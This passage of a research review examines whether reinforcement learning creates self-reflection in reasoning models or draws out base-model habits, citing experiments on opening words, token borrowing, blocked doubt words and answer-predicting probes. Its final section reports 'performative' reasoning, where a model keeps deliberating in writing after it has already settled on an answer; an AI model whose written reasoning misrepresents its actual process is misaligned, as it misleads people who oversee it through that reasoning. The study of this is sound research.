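| Model | Checking (%) | Backtracking (%) | Another approach (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B base, no fixed opening | 50 | 48 | 27 |
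| OLMo-3-7B base, fixed opening | 98 | 100 | 56 |
| OLMo-3-7B after RL | 94 | 99 | 71 |
| Qwen3-14B base, no fixed opening | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B base, fixed opening | 37 | 45 | 16 |
| Qwen3-14B after RL | 31 | 36 | 16 |

A comparison of Qwen3-14B before and after RL alone would suggest that training had created backtracking, since the phrases go from 1 per cent of answers to 36. Yet the base model writes them in 45 per cent of its answers once it has started with "Alright,". The probability of an opening c followed by a continuation y, given the problem x, is

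p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

so RL can change how often the model chooses an opening, how it continues after that opening, or both. Before RL, Qwen3-14B gave "Alright," a probability of 0.04. If 45 per cent of such answers contain a backtracking phrase, they account for about 2 per cent of all answers, which is roughly what the untouched base model shows. RL raised the probability of the opening to 0.58, and 45 per cent of that is 26 per cent. The remaining 10 points may come from other openings, from changed continuations, or from the sampling temperature of 0.6, which favours likely openings. Most of the apparent new habit is therefore an old one that the model seldom had occasion to start.

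Wang and colleagues had the base and trained versions of OLMo-3-7B finish answers that the other had begun, switching models two tokens after the first blank line. When the trained model began and the base model finished, accuracy was 77.7 per cent, slightly above the 75.1 per cent the trained model reached alone. When the base model began and the trained model finished, accuracy was 43.7 per cent, close to the 41.7 per cent the base model reached alone.

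Such phrase counts have the weakness of every keyword search, and they also depend on length. An answer counts if it contains one match, so longer answers are more likely to count, and the typical OLMo-3 answer doubled from 740 to 1,488 tokens with the fixed opening. The counts show that the base model adopts a reflective style for a whole answer, but not how often it goes back over a step. Reflection also doesn't explain the whole gain in accuracy. When OLMo-3-7B began with "To" after the paragraph break, only 5 per cent of its answers contained a checking phrase, but it still solved 56.7 per cent of MATH500, well above its score without a fixed opening.

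### A habit that depends on the prompt

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of "Okay" to OLMo-3's mid-training data, in which the word opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces. To test this, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mixture and repeated that stage of training. With "Chicken" as the opening word, accuracy on MATH500 was 2.4 per cent for a model trained on the unedited mixture and 37.2 per cent for the model trained on the edited one, about as high as with "Okay". The opening word has an effect only because the model has learned what kind of text tends to follow it.

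The result also does not extend equally to all base models. No opening that Wang and colleagues tried worked on Llama-3.1-8B, which stayed at or below 2 per cent on MATH500 with the same prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only two or three points from its best openings and lost about three with "Okay". DeepSeek did not deliberately train V3-Base on such synthetic traces, so an opening word might draw out less reasoning from it than from OLMo-3, but nobody has published a test of this.

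Trained models depend on the prompt too. Under the prompt used during RL, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model wrote backtracking phrases in 98 per cent of its MATH500 answers and solved 89.7 per cent of the problems. Under a different prompt, which asked only for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, the figures fell to 23 and 54.3 per cent. Starting the answer to this second prompt with "Okay" raised them to 99 and 92.4 per cent. RL had tied backtracking largely to the training prompt, and under the other prompt the trained model could sustain it no better than a base model could.

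The same base model can come out of zero-RL with or without the habit of self-reflection. Wang and colleagues' run on Qwen3-4B-Base raised its MATH500 score from 54.9 to 75.4 per cent under the boxed-answer prompt, but the trained model backtracked in fewer than 1 per cent of its answers, which most often opened with "To". The model that Zhang and colleagues trained from the same base opened with "Alright, I have this problem" and wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per AIME answer. The two groups used different training problems, prompts and tests, and the studies do not establish which difference mattered.

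The base model's starting rate also varies with the prompt. Dividing the average number of "Wait"s by the average answer length gives about 0.09 per 1,000 tokens for Zhang and colleagues' base model and 0.9 for the trained one. Kou and colleagues counted the word as absent from Qwen3-4B-Base because its rate was below their threshold of 0.05. Zhang and colleagues used harder problems, from AIME, and a prompt that ended with an opening "think" tag, and either may bring out more hesitation. By the same threshold, RL introduced the word in Kou and colleagues' set-up and amplified it in Zhang and colleagues' set-up.

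### Borrowing from the trained model

Some studies transfer something from the trained model to the weaker one to find out how much has to be transferred. Du and colleagues did this with internal features, which they found with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a language model's hidden state into many directions. Only a few directions are active at a time, and people can interpret many of them. Du and colleagues trained one autoencoder on states from the starting model and all its RL checkpoints together, so that each direction kept its meaning throughout the run. They then pushed the starting model's hidden states along the directions that RL had strengthened.

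With the right steering strength, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 for the model after RL. But the share that were correct in any format changed only modestly, so steering had mostly improved the model's formatting. The starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a base model. Du and colleagues interpret the strengthened directions as arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps, none of which concerns backtracking or verification. The method was also poorly suited to finding directions for either, because the autoencoder learned from states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything it could reconsider.

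Zhang and colleagues used a procedure called RL-replace, in which the base model and the trained model read the same unfinished answer. If both rank the same token as most likely, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the trained model's top token is added to the answer, and both continue from there. Only about 4 per cent of the tokens come from the trained model.

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | Correct at first attempt (%) |
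|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, answer starts with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7 |
| RL-replace | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The opening word alone recovers 35 per cent of the gain from RL, and RL-replace recovers 90.5 per cent. The first few tokens were enough when openings were swapped in OLMo-3, but the AIME problems are harder and the answers longer. With RL-replace, the base model needs help with 4 per cent of the tokens, or about 250 in a 6,200-token answer. It can write the other 96 per cent, but it cannot sustain the trained model's reasoning by itself.

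The borrowed tokens also restored the reflection, since RL-replace answers contained "Wait" an average of 5.74 times each. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text, three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Excluding the 38 that supplied the opening "Alright", only 152 were pause words such as "Wait", about four per answer.

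One of these problems asks for the number of pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. In one answer, the mixed model added them to get 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new heading, but the trained model wrote "Wait", and the text continued with "I need to check if there's any overlap". The base model then wrote most of the check, found that the pair (0, 0) belongs to both families, and gave the correct answer, 117. In 16 attempts on its own, the base model had never checked for an overlap, and two of those attempts had given 118.

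Here the base model could carry out the re-check once it had begun, but did not begin it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., 2025) argues for this distinction between having a skill and habitually using it. A re-check does not always correct the answer, however. In a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the text after a borrowed "Wait" raised a valid doubt about whether the diagonals must lie along the axes, but the solution still relied on that assumption and was wrong.

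Using simple rules to remind the base model to reconsider its work lowered its accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues made it write "Wait" whenever it was about to start a new heading straight after a formula, accuracy fell from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. Inserting the word whenever it was among the base model's five likeliest next tokens gave 6.3 per cent, and all 282 answers that received six or more insertions were wrong. Some of those answers may already have been going wrong, since the rule inserted the word where the model was already fairly likely to write it. But the trained model writes the word nearly as often and does better than the base model, so its advantage must lie in where it puts the word or in what surrounds it.

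The base model's uncertainty about the next token was a very good guide to the positions where RL had changed the probabilities most. A classifier using only information from the base model ranked such a position above an ordinary one about 97 per cent of the time. But neither power sampling restricted to those positions nor a small push towards words beginning with "Re" brought any gain, so knowing the positions was not enough. To test more directly whether RL teaches a model when to reflect, Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only the reflective words among the borrowed tokens and comparing the result with a rule that inserts such words equally often. They have not run this test, so how much of the 90.5 per cent depends on re-checking is unknown.

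## Whether the reflection corrects mistakes

Adding a "Wait" taken from the trained model helped Qwen3-4B correct one answer but left another wrong. If RL only makes such phrases common, the model has learned a way of writing. To show that it has learned a skill, researchers need to find that re-checking corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Liu and colleagues found superficial self-reflection in base models, which is a reason not to assume that it does.

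### Why answers with reflection look worse

Comparing answers that contain reflection with answers that don't usually makes reflection look harmful, but this may be because models reflect more on hard problems, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's average probability of opening a paragraph with "Wait" was 25.8 per cent in wrong answers and 15.4 per cent in correct ones.

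Suppose a model re-checks its work in 1,000 answers, mostly to hard problems, and we know whether each answer was right before the re-check.

| | Right after re-checking | Wrong after re-checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong before | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Re-checking repaired 80 answers and spoiled 10, raising accuracy from 20 to 27 per cent. If the model's other answers, mostly to easy problems, were right 65 per cent of the time, a researcher who saw only the finished answers would compare 27 with 65 per cent and wrongly conclude that re-checking lowers accuracy by 38 points. That gap mainly reflects how many answers were wrong before the re-check, whereas the effect of re-checking depends only on how many answers it repaired and spoiled.

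In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a grid to free a blocked car. Every 50 training steps, they sampled eight answers to each test problem at each of four temperatures. GPT-4o marked "reasoning shifts", in which the model drops one strategy for another. Reasoning shifts are narrower than self-reflection, because a model that re-checks a step and finds it correct has not shifted. The prompts also invited the model to reconsider, so not all of the shifts were spontaneous.

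Shifts in strategy occurred in about 6.3 per cent of more than a million answers and did not become more common during training. Answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B were right 2.6 per cent of the time if they contained a shift and 16.4 per cent if they didn't. But this model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, and it shifted strategy in 14.3 per cent of its attempts on these puzzles, compared with 2.6 per cent in mathematics and 1.2 per cent in crosswords. Rush Hour therefore accounts for about 83 per cent of the answers with a shift, so the pooled figures mostly compare failed Rush Hour attempts with everything else.

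In mathematics alone, the gap was 18.4 points (14.4 against 32.7 per cent). It shrank to 8.3 points when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a regression that compares answers to the same problem, so more than half of it came from differences between problems. The shift may not have caused the remaining 8.3 points either. If a model changes strategy mainly on attempts that started badly, those answers can still be worse on average, even when the change helps.

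Other parts of the study are less reliable. In crosswords, answers with a shift were 10.5 points more accurate in one analysis and 6.2 points less accurate in another, although both covered the same number of answers. The paper gives DeepSeek-R1's rate of shifts as at most 0.25 per cent in one place and nearly 5 per cent in another. R1 also solved only about 53 per cent of MATH500 in this test, while the best models exceed 95 per cent, so something in the set-up probably held it back. The trained models had at most 1,000 steps of RL and gained only 4 to 8 points in mathematics. That their reflection did not increase is therefore weak evidence about R1-Zero, which trained for much longer.

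Comparing answers to the same problem controls for difficulty, but not for a bad start. Researchers can control for both by comparing the model's answer before and after a re-check. They can also add an expression of doubt to an unfinished answer, or prevent the model from writing one, and compare the result with what the model does from the same point when left alone.

### R1-Zero compared with itself

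Only Liu and colleagues have used the same-problem comparison to test R1-Zero itself. They selected MATH questions for which at least one of eight R1-Zero answers contained self-reflection, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained self-reflection with those that did not. The reflective answers were no more accurate than the others in nearly half of the cases.

This is roughly what we would expect if reflection made no difference, since the reflective group would then come out ahead on about half of the questions by chance. But reflection could still help without this comparison showing it. R1-Zero solves most MATH problems reliably, and reflection cannot improve accuracy where both groups score 100 per cent. Small groups also add noise. If only 10 of the 100 answers contain reflection and their true accuracy is 80 per cent, the measured accuracy will typically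 be off by about 13 points. R1-Zero may also reflect mainly on attempts that have already gone wrong.

Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the finished model. They note that self-reflection may have helped during training by making the model explore more, which a test of the finished model can't detect.

### The first answer and the last

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, compared the first answer in a solution with later answers in the same solution. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked every line that states a possible final answer, and a rule-based checker graded each of these candidates. Kang and colleagues count everything after the first candidate as reflection, so they can see whether the model changed its answer while reflecting and whether the change improved it.

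In more than 90 per cent of cases, the next candidate answer was the same as the previous one, whether right or wrong. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2 per cent of cases. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate took up 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The figure of 2 per cent understates what re-checking can do, because it includes checks of answers that were already right and counts every repeated confirmation of the same result. A better estimate comes from another experiment, in which Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it stated a first candidate answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent. So 19.1 per cent of the answers were wrong when the model stopped early, and letting it continue would have corrected about a fifth of these, after subtracting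 any right answers it spoiled. On MATH500, where accuracy fell from 97.4 to 94.4 per cent, continuing corrected more than half. These shares are probably too high, because the detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had stated a real answer.

The models also gave more candidate answers per solution on easy sets such as MATH500 than on AIME. Hard problems may make a model hesitate more before it reaches an answer, which would make reflective answers look worse in a raw comparison. But these models checked more after reaching an answer when the problem was easy, so the same comparison makes answers with this kind of reflection look better than they should.

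Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after RL to see what it contributes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the first candidate answer rose by 7.7 points, while the gain from subsequent reflection grew by only 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Both models had already been through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so RL applied directly to a base model, as in R1-Zero, might have a different effect.

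The method also counts any correction made before the first candidate answer as part of the first try. If a model drops a minus sign in the third line, corrects it in the sixth and then states the right result, Kang and colleagues record a correct first answer and no reflection. DeepSeek's "aha" transcript, in which the model starts again before reaching a result, would not count as reflection either. RL could therefore have made models better at fixing intermediate steps, and the gain would appear as better first answers.

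Kang and colleagues then tried to teach correction directly by fine-tuning two instruction-following models, based on Llama and Qwen, on solutions to about 6,000 problems. They varied the share of solutions in which a right candidate answer follows a wrong one from 0 to 100 per cent. Whatever the share, the trained models followed a wrong candidate with a right one only 3.6 to 5.9 per cent of the time, and examples of correction brought no consistent improvement. Kou and colleagues needed only 512 examples to make a model write "wait" regularly. Models seem to learn to write the word from examples much more easily than they learn to correct an answer.

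### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Re-checking can also make an answer worse. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, calls this an "Oops Moment" and describes two cases from a zero-RL run on Qwen2.5-32B. In one, the model has the right answer, writes "Wait, let me double check...", and introduces a condition about non-isomorphic cycle graphs that is not part of the problem. It then gives the wrong answer, 15. In the other, the model's reasoning goes wrong after it writes "However, re-examining the problem...".

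Two examples can't show how often reflection does this, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted changes in both directions. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each problem, then queried it again with the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." This gave 320,000 pairs of answers in mathematics. The counts in the table are in thousands and are calculated from the reported accuracy of the first pass and the number of answers that changed.

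| First pass | Right on the second pass | Wrong on the second pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79.6 | 23.5 | 103.1 |
| Wrong | 50.6 | 166.4 | 216.9 |

Accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, and the gain was larger on problems where the model had been most uncertain about its next tokens. The model corrected 23.3 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 22.8 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy improved because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 70 per cent would gain 7 points and lose 16.

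Sampling the same model again under the same conditions would turn about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Here the second pass corrected more than twice as many answers as it spoiled, so chance alone does not explain the gain. Reconsidering may not be the reason, though, because the cue also asks the model to think step by step, which can help by itself. A second pass with only the step-by-step instruction would separate the two effects. The cue made little difference in crosswords, where the second pass corrected 5,380 answers and spoiled 5,004.

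### Errors that nothing in the text reveals

The strongest argument for reflection is that it can catch errors that leave no visible trace. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, distinguish reactive correction, which follows an obvious contradiction or a failed check, from proactive correction, in which a model questions a step when nothing has visibly gone wrong. A solution can stay orderly line by line while drifting away from the right answer, and then nothing triggers reactive correction.

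Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 look for answers in which a model left a wrong path and reached the right result. Among 4,800 answers by each of six Qwen models without reasoning training, mostly base models, fewer than 1 per cent fitted this pattern, and no model had more than nine proactive cases. Four reasoning models each had between 622 and 755 such answers, of which 22 to 35 per cent were proactive. Qwen3-8B-Base had 22 corrected answers, while its reasoning version, Qwen3-8B, had 755.

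If the reasoning models also wrote 4,800 answers each, they successfully corrected themselves in 13 to 16 per cent of them, far more than the 1.4 to 3.5 points that Kang and colleagues attribute to reflection. The two results are compatible if most corrections happen before the model first states an answer, because Kang and colleagues don't count those. But Kim and colleagues' count relies on an automated judge and includes only successful corrections, so we can't subtract the answers that reflection made wrong. All four reasoning models were also trained partly or wholly by imitation, so we can't attribute the increase to RL alone.

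Most of the proactive doubts were unfounded. On average, only 24.4 per cent occurred on a wrong path, and the share ranged from 15.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B to 37.3 per cent for the smallest of the four models. Doubts raised at random would do as well if about a quarter of the paths were wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that even an unreliable warning is better than none, but that depends on how much harm false alarms do. If one doubt in four is justified, re-checking raises accuracy only if it is more than three times as likely to repair a wrong path as to spoil a right one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's small model would fail this condition, because its two rates were nearly equal. The reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied may well meet it, since they rarely changed an answer once they had stated it.

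Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of expressing doubt in an experiment that avoids confounding by problem difficulty. They cut off wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base after 20, 50, 80 or 90 per cent of their length and let the model continue each one four times. In some runs, they first inserted a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", which does not identify the error. In a control run, they inserted nothing, to measure how often a new attempt succeeds by luck. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* did not measure this.

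Inserting a phrase expressing doubt led the models to correct about 15 per cent of the failed solutions. When a model continued a solution from the 90 per cent mark, it still corrected some answers with such a phrase, but almost none without one. The base models could therefore use an expression of doubt to find errors they would otherwise have left in place.

Kim and colleagues inserted the phrases only into incorrect solutions, so the 15 per cent measures how often mistakes were corrected, but not how often the same phrases would spoil a correct solution. Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules to insert "Wait" regardless of whether a solution was going wrong, and this did more harm than good.

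### Removing the words

If reflection helps, preventing a model from expressing it should lower its accuracy. Hwang and colleagues blocked the tokens that were more probable in wrong answers than in right ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, these tokens were "wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if". They averaged the scores on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

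| Model | Nothing blocked (%) | Tokens linked to wrong answers blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.0 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2 | 71.2 |

In the first two models, words like "wait" appear more often with wrong answers, but they also help to prevent them. We would expect this if a model writes "wait" mostly when its reasoning is going wrong and sometimes corrects itself as a result. The third model, s1.1-32B, had learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples and did slightly better without the words. Hwang and colleagues suspect that it had copied the pattern without learning how to use it.

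In a similar test, Kim and colleagues blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in two distilled R1 models, and performance dropped by around 10 per cent. The test may underestimate what doubt contributes, because the models sometimes expressed it in other words, or overestimate it, because the ban also covers ordinary uses of words like "check". Hwang and colleagues' ban on "in" and "if" may lead to overestimation for the same reason. Chenlong Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that removing words like "wait" can make reasoning more efficient in some settings.

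To stop models from working around the ban, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned them on 800 of their own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0 to 43.3 per cent, a large drop even for a test with only 30 problems. But expressing less doubt may not be the only cause. The training data included only problems that the model solved without voicing doubt, which were probably easier than average, and the solutions may have been shorter too. Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent, although it had hardly corrected itself before. The fine-tuning must have harmed it in some other way, and may have harmed the distilled models in the same way. Fine-tuning on the same number of solutions to the same problems, with the doubts left in, would show how much of the drop comes from removing them.

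### Doubt and the answer the model expects to give

Another approach is to track which answer a model favours as it writes. Hwang and colleagues cut solutions off at successive points, prompted the model for its answer, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct one. In solutions that ended correctly, this probability jumped at some point rather than rising steadily. They call a "wait" before the jump a rethink and one after it a recall. At a recall the model already favours the right answer, so reflection can confirm that answer or lead away from it, but there is little left to correct.

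"Wait" was more useful in some models than in others. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote it about one and a half times as often as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But a "wait" from the distilled R1 model was about four times as likely to lead to a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer within the next 384 tokens. The distilled model seems to have learned from its larger training set to write the word where reconsidering would help.

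The timing doesn't prove that "wait" causes the jump. Models of this kind can write the word dozens of times in one solution, so many jumps will occur near a "wait" by coincidence. A model may also write "wait" because it has just found the idea that leads to the right answer. Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and say that researchers would need to intervene on individual uses of "wait" to test their effect.

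Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The probes are small classifiers that predict from a model's hidden states, as it reasons, which of four options it will finally choose. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, the probes could predict the final choice very early, long before another language model could do so from the text. The researchers call the reasoning in between "performative", because the model continues to deliberate in writing after it has settled on an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the two predictions improved at closer to the same pace, which suggests that the model was still working out its answer as it wrote.

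Even so, when Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations, it found them almost exclusively in answers where the probe's prediction also shifted a great deal. They seldom appeared when the model giving the answer was confident throughout. This is evidence that RL does more than train models to imitate doubt, at least for the more explicit changes of mind.

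The link between shifts in the probe's prediction and written reconsideration is weaker evidence that the doubt corrects anything. The probe predicts the answer the model will give, so a large shift could just as well lead from a right answer to a wrong one. The comparison between answers, like the raw comparison of accuracy, is also weakened because a hard question may cause both the shift and the reconsideration. If the written doubt changed the model's mind, the shift should come at or soon after the point where the model reconsiders. Boppana and colleagues report inconsistent results on whether the two coincide within an answer.
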